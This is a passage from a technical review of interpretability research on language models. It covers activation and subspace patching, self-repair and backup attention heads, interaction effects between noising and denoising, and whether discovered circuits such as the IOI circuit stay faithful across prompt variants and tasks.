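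Whether a subspace patch misleads depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the patch moves an activation only along directions that don't affect the next layer's output, claims about that output are safe. In Makelov and colleagues' toy example, the patch adds (2, 2, 0), which changes both h₁ and h₂, but only the change to h₂ affects that output.

Grant and colleagues give an example of a harmful change in a network that adds up three ReLU units and answers "A" if the total is above zero. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄. To turn a "B" into an "A", the researcher adds the difference between the average activations of the two classes, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). One kind of B input has the activation (0, 0, 1, 0), which becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now has a value of 0.5 and the other two stay at zero, so the network answers "A" only because of a unit that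 no natural input activates.

Such a change can also stay hidden until the context is different. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", and a context signal to the network. Normally, the network answers "C" only if this signal is above 1. After the patch, a signal above 0.75 is enough, so the patch looks correct in every context where the signal is below 0.75 but produces the wrong answer when it is between 0.75 and 1. A researcher could easily mistake this for a failure of the circuit to transfer, even though the unpatched model works the same way in both contexts.

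Their remedy adds a penalty to DAS during training. For each swap, the researcher works out which values the variables should have afterwards, collects natural activations that have those values, and averages them. The penalty, which they call the counterfactual latent loss, measures how far the patched activation h is from this average c:

$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac12\|h - c\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(h, c)$$

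DAS then minimises its usual loss plus a small multiple of this one. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small penalties brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without reducing interchange-intervention accuracy, so at least some of the divergence in the original experiment was unnecessary.

They also tested a modified version of the loss, which applies only to the subspaces that hold the variables, on an artificial classification task. Training with this loss alone reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% either way. More importantly for transfer, subspaces found with this loss on one group of classes worked better on another group than those found by ordinary DAS. Across these runs, the distance during training explained about 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. This is encouraging,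 but the task is very simple, with only two meaningful dimensions and ten classes.

The penalty also treats all divergence alike, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden unit. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful from harmless divergence. For now, they recommend that researchers report any divergence outside the directions that the next layer ignores, and test whether a patch has the same effect in different contexts.

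## The case that a component's role depends on the rest of the network

A patching experiment changes one part of a model while the rest keeps running, so a component's score depends partly on what the rest is doing. If that dependence is strong, the score describes the component only in one context. A circuit built from such scores could then fail on new prompts even if every head and neuron still computes what it did before.

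### Heads that take over when others are removed

The IOI circuit is an early example of heads whose roles depend on the rest of the network. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads copy the right name to the output. They ran path patching again on the damaged model, found that other heads were now writing the answer, and labelled the eight most influential ones Backup Name Movers. These heads were already active before the knockout. Four resembled Name Movers, two copied both names about equally, and two copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

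Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They measured each layer's importance in two ways on 1,209 factual prompts. The first was the direct effect, which is how much the layer's output directly raises the logit of the model's top answer. The second was how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts.

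They expected the top answer's logit to fall by at least the removed layer's direct effect, since removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller. After they removed an attention layer, a later one often contributed more than usual, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. This makes it unclear whether to credit an answer to the layer that normally produces it or to the layers that would produce it if that layer were removed.

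Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. The neurons responsible varied too. For one head in Pythia-160M, no last-layer neuron ranked among the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

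Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the normalisation scales up whatever is left.

Copy suppression explains another part of the self-repair. When the Name Movers stop predicting a name, head 10.7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues estimate that the two Negative Name Movers account for 39% of the self-repair after a knockout of the Name Movers. The backup heads instead attend less to a name while the Name Movers are copying it, and more once the copying stops.

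Even the label "backup" depends on the prompts. Rushing and Nanda saw these heads move names on ordinary text with nothing knocked out. They could also make the heads move names by feeding them the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read.

All of these experiments damage the model, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a by-product of putting it in states it would never reach on its own. However, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something similar in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of neighbouring layers have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where zero would mean they were unrelated. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The number of corrections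 also depends on the token, averaging about 12.4 for a newline and 7.6 for the word "sustainability" in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup heads in IOI, but it suggests that compensation is part of how many newer models normally work.

### Why noising and denoising disagree

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains these problems with logic gates. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, they form an OR gate. Corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, so noising misses both. Denoising finds them because restoring either one restores the answer. If the answer needs both heads, they form an AND gate, which noising finds and denoising misses. The paper suggests that backup heads behave like OR gates, and that a later head that depends on an earlier one behaves like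 an AND gate.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn this into a general result. Call the clean prompt a and the corrupted prompt a′. Let M be the component under study, and let Y(a, M(a′)) be the output when the model runs on a but M has its activation from a′. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores M, so it measures

$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

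which is the pure indirect effect. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and corrupts M, so it measures

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

which is the natural indirect effect. Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction effect:

$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

INT is therefore how much larger M's effect is when the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt than when it runs on the corrupted one. PIE and NIE are both indirect effects in the sense of causal mediation analysis, and they differ only in which prompt the rest of the network runs on.

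The table shows this for two heads, M and B, that each output 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt. The last column is for a network that adds the two heads' outputs.

| | M OR B | M AND B | M + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both corrupted, Y(a′) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only M clean, Y(a′, M(a)) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only M corrupted, Y(a, M(a′)) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both clean, Y(a) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PIE | 1 | 0 | 1 |
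| NIE | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| INT | −1 | +1 | 0 |

M does the same thing in all three networks, but its scores range from 0 to 1. Most circuit searches use noising, which would make M look useless in the first network and essential in the second.

Self-repair produces an interaction only if the share of M's output that it cancels depends on the prompt. If a later layer always cancels 70% of what M writes, noising and denoising both give M 30% of its direct effect, and INT is zero. The variation that Patrawala and colleagues found between tokens suggests that the cancelled share often does depend on the prompt.

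### When the interaction is large

Two conditions make INT small. One is that the clean and corrupted prompts are close. Suppose the output is M × (1 + B), and heads M and B both rise from 0 on the corrupted prompt to d on the clean one. Then PIE is d, NIE is d + d², and INT is d². If d is 1, noising gives M twice the score that denoising does. If d is 0.1, noising gives 0.11 and denoising gives 0.10, so the choice between them hardly matters.

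In a real network, M and everything that bypasses it are vectors. Let δ_M and δ_B be how far each moves between the two prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where H̄ holds the average second derivatives (the curvature) of everything downstream. This gives the other condition. If the downstream layers are affine, meaning that they only multiply by fixed weights and add constants, they have no curvature, and INT is zero however far apart the prompts are.

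To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of a model's heads by NIE and again by PIE, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists:

| Task | Model | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word switches between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names are swapped | 0.919 |
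| IOI | GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| IOI | GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to how similar the prompts are. This explanation doesn't quite fit, because the Greater-Than prompts also differ in only one number. The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are better evidence, since only the corruption changes between them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the activations of six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts.

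### Individual heads in the IOI circuit

A rank correlation gives the many heads that do almost nothing as much weight as the important ones, so individual heads are worth looking at. The values for each head are averages over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
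|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring head 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by almost 2.6, but corrupting it in a clean run lowers the difference by only about 0.3. Neither number is obviously the head's true importance, because other heads can compensate when 9.9 is corrupted, and the increase from restoring it is probably inflated. The corrupted prompt doesn't contain the name "Mary", so head 10.7 has no earlier appearance of the name to attend to and can't suppress it when 9.9 writes it.

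The missing name also helps explain why the Induction and Duplicate Token heads have a PIE near zero. Restoring one of them gives later heads the position of the repeated name, but those heads still can't copy "Mary" from a prompt that doesn't contain it. Denoising therefore makes these heads look irrelevant, although the circuit needs them on the clean prompt.

Rushing and Nanda are less worried about this kind of distortion. Self-repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest, so they expect the important ones to stand out anyway. Head 9.9 fits this expectation, since it drops to 12th place by NIE but would still be included in a circuit of 26 heads. The distortion is still a problem for 9.6, because a search that ranks heads by the absolute size of their effect would keep it, but the researcher would conclude that it harms the task.

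Path patching avoids part of the problem. Wang and colleagues correctly identified head 9.6 as helpful because they patched only its direct path to the output and froze the other heads, so those heads could not compensate. But the frozen heads still have their values from the clean prompt, and when the receiver is a later head's query, the effect also depends on where that head was already attending. Path patching therefore controls the context more tightly, but its results are still specific to that context.

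### Why removing more heads can do less damage

Researchers use individual scores to choose a set of heads, then test the whole set at once. This adds another kind of interaction, because the effect of patching one head depends on which others are patched. For two heads or groups, A and B,

$$\text{effect of both} = \text{NIE}(A) + \text{NIE}(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B)$$

where xINT is the cross-interaction. Its sign is the reverse of INT's for the two gates. With an OR gate, each head has an NIE of 0 and removing both has an effect of 1, so xINT is +1. With an AND gate, each head's NIE is 1 and removing both still has an effect of only 1, so xINT is −1.

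Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of the IOI circuit's 26 heads with their corrupted values, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did the same to all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, replacing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference less than replacing the 26, so a few odd prompts can't explain the result.

The other 118 heads explain why ablating the circuit alone lowers the logit difference more (by 4.75) than ablating every head does (by 3.68). Ablating only these 118 heads lowers it by 1.44, so they help the model when the circuit is intact. When the circuit has already been ablated, ablating them raises the logit difference by about 1.08, so they must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The cross-interaction is the difference between these two effects, −2.52, and the total drop is 4.75 +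 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.68, allowing for rounding. The logit difference is normally about 3.6 in favour of the right name, so ablating every head brings it close to zero, while ablating only the circuit makes the wrong name more likely than the right one.

This also affects faithfulness scores. Using the standard formula, with all heads ablated as the floor, the circuit's faithfulness on these numbers is about (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68 = 0.61. Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% differently, so the two figures aren't comparable.

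MLP layers interact in the same way. In GPT-2 small's Greater-Than circuit, the damage is 0.374 from ablating MLP 1, 0.517 from ablating MLP 2, and 1.107 from ablating both, more than the sum of 0.891. So each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other, and testing them one at a time understates the importance of both. Earlier work described the circuit's early MLP layers mostly as a chain, in which each layer relies on the ones before it, but in a pure chain, ablating two layers should do less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

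### What this means for transfer

An OR gate shows how a circuit can fail to transfer while its parts stay the same. Suppose heads M and B can each produce the answer alone, and both fire on the first set of prompts. A search that removes components one at a time will remove whichever head it tests first, because the other still produces the answer. If it keeps B, the circuit has a perfect faithfulness of 1. If only M responds to the wording of the second set, the full model still gets the answer, but the circuit lacks M and has a faithfulness of 0. M's NIE has gone from 0 to 1, although neither head has changed the rule it follows.

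Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove a related result for circuits made of AND gates, OR gates and ADDERs, which are sums like M + B. The smallest faithful circuit needs every edge of an AND or ADDER gate, but only one edge of each OR gate, and any one will do. So a single set of prompts can have many equally faithful circuits, and the faithfulness score doesn't show which of them will work on other prompts. Chen and colleagues also argue that gradient-based methods such as edge attribution patching miss OR gates completely when they use noising.

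A head's measured importance can change even when the clean prompts stay the same. When the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, Induction head 5.5 has the second-highest NIE in the model. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names, all four Induction heads fall out of the top 26. This is probably because the swapped prompt still has a repeated name, so these heads produce much the same signal on the clean and corrupted prompts.

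Scores also vary widely across prompts within IOI. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts is larger than its average size. New templates add more variation.

Head 10.7 shows that a component can keep its function while its effect on the task changes from harmful to helpful. On IOI it normally hurts the model, with an NIE of −1.25. Ablating S-Inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm, to −0.62, and ablating the three Name Movers instead makes 10.7 help the model, with an NIE of +0.27. A description of what 10.7 computes doesn't need to mention the other heads, but whether it belongs in a circuit depends on them.

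If a component's role depends on the rest of the network, a circuit may fail on new prompts because the context has changed. This weakens the common argument that such failures show heads and neurons are the wrong units. Smaller units would not necessarily transfer better, because a neuron or a learned feature also shares the residual stream with everything that bypasses it.

A test on artificial models supports this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 models built with Tracr, which compiles a written program into a transformer and gives each of the program's variables its own subspace. INT was essentially zero everywhere in 99 of them. In the other 30, it was sometimes nonzero, which can happen when an operation combines two variables that both change, for example by comparing two counts. Because the right units in these models are known in advance, the nonzero cases show that interaction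 effects aren't a reliable sign of having chosen the wrong units. Compiled models are also poor tests for circuit-finding methods, since most of them lack the interaction effects that make real models difficult.

### Interaction as a diagnostic

Although NIE mixes PIE with INT, Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against removing INT and ranking heads by PIE alone. On IOI, ranking by PIE would drop eight of the nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads from the top 26. Fully controlling for interactions would mean testing every combination of components, which is impossible in a large model. They instead recommend measuring INT as a diagnostic, because a large INT indicates that a score depends on the context, and its sign gives a clue to the reason.

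A large INT shows that a component matters much more, or much less, in one of the two contexts, but a small INT may just mean that the contexts were too similar to reveal a difference. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, INT almost disappears across the IOI circuit, even though the Name Movers still have backups and the S-Inhibition heads still rely on the Induction heads. A researcher who used only that corruption would wrongly conclude that the scores were safe to use elsewhere.

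The sign of INT is harder to interpret. It is positive both for the heads that supply the S-Inhibition heads with information and for the Negative Name Movers, although the two groups have very different roles. A negative INT suggests redundancy, but backup heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 all have negative INTs, and ablating the Name Movers changes these heads' effects by at most 0.02. Head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.07, but the same ablation raises its NIE from 0.05 to 0.31, so it is a much better example of a backup.

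Cross-interactions separate some of these cases. All 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head have a negative xINT, as in an AND gate, while all eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head with a Negative Name Mover have a positive one. An OR gate also gives a positive xINT, but the heads in these eight pairs are not redundant, because the S-Inhibition heads help produce the prediction that the Negative Name Movers then suppress.

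Vaidyanathan and colleagues knew which groups of heads to test because Wang and colleagues had already found them by knocking out heads together. They acknowledge that INT doesn't replace this kind of search, and that its results would be harder to interpret in a model whose functions are spread over many components. So far, the evidence that INT reveals what a head does comes almost entirely from one circuit whose groups were already known.

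Chen and colleagues propose a simpler approach, which *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) also adopts. They find one circuit by noising and another by denoising, then compare them. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDERs. This is a sensible way to build a more complete circuit, because it should recover components that either method would miss alone. But it loses too much information to describe how the components work together. If the rule were applied to the IOI heads with a cut-off of 26, it would count head 9.9 as part of an ADDER, because the head would appear in both circuits, even though it has the most negative INT in the IOI circuit. The rule also has no gate for a head like 10.7, which can help or harm depending on the other heads.

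Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to try several kinds of corrupted prompt is probably more useful for questions about transfer than either method alone. INT compares only two contexts, and a head whose score holds across many contexts is a better candidate for a circuit that has to work on new prompts.

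## Whether a circuit still works when the prompts change

The IOI circuit's simple algorithm is to find the name that appears twice, stop the Name Movers from attending to it, and copy the other name. If both names appear twice, the algorithm has no way to choose. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) used this limitation to test how far the circuit generalises. Its DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object ("Mary") twice, as often as the subject ("John"), and its TripleIO prompts mention it three times. GPT-2 small still favours the right name on both.

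The circuit also works on DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, and more strongly than the full model. Its faithfulness was 0.895 on ordinary IOI prompts, 1.285 on DoubleIO and 2.586 on TripleIO. Scores so far above 1 are a bad sign, although they could be mistaken for excellent transfer.

Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the knockout procedure that researchers use to test a circuit. The IOI circuit includes each head only at certain positions, so it includes the Duplicate Token and Induction heads at the second "John" but not at the repeated "Mary". Knocking out everything else removes the signal that "Mary" has also appeared before. The S-Inhibition heads then receive a signal about only one repeated name, as they would on an ordinary prompt. The paper calls this S2 Hacking, after the usual label for the second "John". The full model lacks this advantage because its heads can detect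 both repeats.

The circuits for the new prompts reused all 26 of the original heads and added only 10 or 20 edges. (One Previous Token head, 2.2, was sensitive to the order of the names.) This is good evidence that heads are reusable parts, but the published algorithm for what they jointly compute doesn't explain how the full model gets these prompts right.

### Failures on the original prompts

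A circuit can also fail when the task and template stay the same. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's.

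| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python docstrings | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found romantic objects (a kiss or a necklace) in six of the ten worst pairs, and suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts.

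Another pattern fits all ten pairs. The right answer is always a woman's name, the subject is always a man's name, and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names. Components outside the circuit may therefore carry information about gender, and ablating them would replace it with the wrong gender. The ten pairs contain only six different sentences, so neither pattern is well established, but both suggest that the circuit is missing something.

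This test is harsher than the one the circuit was built to pass. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, while the original work was about the choice between two names, and by that standard answering "them" isn't clearly a mistake. The corrupted prompts also changed the object and the place, which the original prompts did not. When the corrupted prompts were matched in the original way, the circuits did better on average. But the worst IOI case was still more than 15 standard deviations from the mean, and in the worst cases the circuit failed at the task itself by repeating the subject or taking a name from the corrupted prompt.

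The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top answer matched the model's. The divergence came from pairs like 1694 and 1601, where the ordinary prompt allows very few later years and the corrupted one allows nearly all of them. So some circuits are more complete than others, and a researcher who sees a circuit fail on new prompts should first check how often it fails on the original ones.

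### Thirty-two versions of four tasks

The largest direct test of transfer is in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, where Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of four tasks:

- IOI, with variants such as a third person, a passive sentence, or "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names.
- Entity binding, where the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what one of the boxes contains. The variants change the length of the list, the position of the box in question, the punctuation or the kind of label.
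- Addition, with two or three numbers, in symbols or in words.
- Sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated list of names and has to match two, three or four tokens of context.

They used EAP-IG on 600 prompts from each variant to find a circuit, keeping the top 5% of edges. They then tested the circuit on 200 held-out prompts from another variant that differed in only one respect. Not every model can do every task, so there were 10 pairs of variants for GPT-2 small, 60 for Qwen2.5-7B and 66 for Llama-3.1-8B.

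Faithfulness varies from one set of test prompts to another even when the circuit and the task stay the same, so Rai and colleagues needed a threshold for what counts as a failure. For each variant, they drew two random resamples of its test prompts, scored the variant's own circuit on both, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile as the variant's noise floor. A circuit from variant i fails on variant j if

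$$f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j) > \max(\epsilon_i, \epsilon_j)$$

where f is faithfulness, C is a variant's circuit, D is its test prompts and ε is its noise floor. The median floor was 0.056, and the largest was 0.219.

| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
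| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One-way transfer is by far the most common outcome. In some cases, one variant probably needs everything the other needs and more. For example, the circuit for adding three numbers also works for two, but the circuit for two doesn't work for three. One-way transfer of this kind doesn't require separate mechanisms. The variants could also have distinct mechanisms that share some parts, and transfer scores can't distinguish these cases. Edge overlap doesn't help much either, since its median is 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways.

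Sequence completion transferred in all nine pairs. It is the standard task for induction heads, whose role researchers can describe without mentioning any particular prompt, so one would expect it to transfer. But the test was also easier, since the three variants differed only in how much context the model had to match.

The most striking failure is in entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts list eight objects in eight boxes, and the variants differ only in which position the question is about. For each position, the table compares the faithfulness of the circuit found for the first position with that of the circuit found for that position.

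| Position in question | First-position circuit | That position's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

At the eighth position, the first-position circuit scores 0.27, while a circuit dedicated to that position scores 0.93. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-position circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) Rai and colleagues describe transfer as weakening with distance. Edge overlap does fall steadily, but faithfulness falls only slowly up to the seventh position and then drops sharply at the eighth. All three entity-binding pairs that fail in both directions also involve the eighth position. The model may therefore handle the last item differently, perhaps because it comes right before the question.

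The other four two-way failures are all in IOI. Replacing names with letters makes transfer fail in both directions in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scores 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. On names, the letter circuit scores 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. These losses are substantial, but each circuit still recovers more than half of the behaviour.

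### How far to trust the counts

The noise floor covers only the variation from the choice of test prompts. It leaves out the variation from rerunning the search on new training prompts, which can be large, since circuits from two halves of one variant overlapped only modestly. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts that mention the subject first scored 0.85 on a mixture of both name orders, while the circuit found on the mixture itself scored 0.73. When a circuit from other prompts instead scores about 0.12 lower than the mixture's own, that gap could also be partly due to chance.

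The rule also treats higher faithfulness as better even above 1, the score at which a circuit matches the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two, where the native circuit scored 1.11. This counts as successful transfer, although 1.98 is far from matching the model. In one of the seven two-way failures, the eighth-position circuit scored 0.96 on the third position, where the native circuit scored 1.08. This counts as a failure, although the transferred circuit is closer to the model.

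A rule based on distance from 1 would therefore change some of the counts in both directions. The first-position circuit would still fail at the eighth position, and the name and letter circuits in GPT-2 small would still fail too. The exact split of 43, 86 and 7 looks unreliable, but the finding that circuits often fail on other versions of the same task looks sound.

### One circuit for two tasks

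If a task contains several mechanisms, a circuit found by searching over mixed prompts might have poor faithfulness, which would warn the researcher. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing tasks that have little in common, such as addition and entity binding. They built a dataset that was half one task and half the other, kept the total at 600 prompts, and searched it for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B.

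| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits are useless on each other's task, but the circuit from the mixture does at least as well on each task as the separate circuit for that task. Of its edges, 28% appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. So the search combined parts of two mechanisms in one circuit rather than finding a shared mechanism. The circuit was large enough to hold both parts, because 5% of the roughly one million edges in a model of this size is about 50,000.

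The mixture doesn't have to be balanced. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, which is worse than ablating everything. When IOI prompts made up 30% of the dataset, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's faithfulness, and at 40% it matched the dedicated circuit.

Mixing doesn't always work this way. With the cruder EAP method, the circuit from the addition and entity-binding mixture scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore present the result as something that can happen without being visible in the faithfulness score. IOI datasets usually mix templates and name orders, so a high score on such a dataset is no evidence that the model handles all of them in the same way, though this is a common inference.

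### Sorting the prompts before the search

Their remedy is to group the prompts first and then search for one circuit per group:

1. Score every edge on every prompt separately, using the same attribution method as the circuit search.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only which edges are in the set.
3. Compress these lists to 20 numbers per prompt, and sort the prompts into clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method.
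4. Run the ordinary circuit search on each cluster.

A mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small split into seven clusters, and none contained prompts from both tasks.

Within a task, the results were less clear. For the seven pairs that fail in both directions, all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in a cluster dominated by a single variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. But clusters can reflect wording rather than mechanism, so a more important test is whether the clusters' circuits work on different prompts. In four of the seven pairs they clearly did, with each circuit covering one variant, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups produced a boundary between the prompts their circuits work on in two of the seven pairs. For pairs with one-way or two-way transfer, clustering was not consistently better than random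 splitting.

The researchers also had to specify the number of variants, because the automatic choice split these smaller datasets too finely. Someone with an unlabelled dataset wouldn't know that number. Clustering is therefore useful for generating hypotheses about where a task divides, and Rai and colleagues claim no more than that. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster, which a researcher would need to know to predict whether a circuit will transfer.

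### How much of the variation is search noise

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* tries to separate real differences between prompts from instability in the search. Wu, Tonin and Cevher start with a flaw in EAP-IG. Both EAP-IG and their replacement, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K steps. Let aₖ be a number that an edge carries at step k, and gₖ the gradient of the output measure with respect to it. The two methods score the edge as

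$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a_K - a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

and add up the results if the edge carries several numbers. EAP-IG gives every step's gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights it by how far the activation moved during that step.

Suppose an activation a goes from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there. It contributes 2a to the output until it reaches 1, and its contribution is flat after that, so the gradients for the two steps are 2 and 0. The output changes by 2. CEAP gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, while EAP-IG gives ½ × (2 + 0) = 1, because it gives half of its weight to a step in which a doesn't change. When the output is a sum of separate branches, EAP-IG can rank the branches in the wrong order, but Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that CEAP always ranks them by their true patching effects.

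They then drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a larger dataset, searched for a circuit using each set, and compared the results. Across three tasks and four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and were about as faithful. Some of the disagreement between circuits is therefore noise from the scoring method, which better methods can reduce.

### Templates that share almost no edges

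Better scoring did not remove the differences between templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped heavily, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Noise can't easily explain this pattern, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group. Circuits also differed by template on IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

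The near-zero overlap is much lower than any Rai and colleagues found between variants of a task. Even the pairs that failed in both directions had an overlap of at least 0.30. Their overlaps may be higher partly because their circuits keep 5% of all edges, which leaves room for many edges that several variants use. Circuits that share few edges can also sometimes be interchangeable.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher next asked whether training could make a model use the same circuit for every template. They studied models trained to have very few nonzero weights, which earlier work had found to have smaller and more readable circuits. With so few weights, a model might merge its redundant circuits. On two coding tasks (choosing the right quotation mark, and choosing between "else" and "elif"), the circuits for different templates did overlap more as the models became sparser. But overlap between different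 tasks rose by about as much as overlap between templates did on the quotation-mark task. Overlap may therefore have risen only because a sparse model has fewer parts and reuses them for more purposes. Even the sparse models still used different circuits for different templates.

### Very poor scores on single prompts

Even a circuit that is faithful on average can do terribly on individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher measure this as unfaithfulness,

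$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where Q is how much the output measure changes between the corrupted and clean prompts. One subject–verb prompt had an unfaithfulness of 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 with a larger one, even though the search used that prompt alone.

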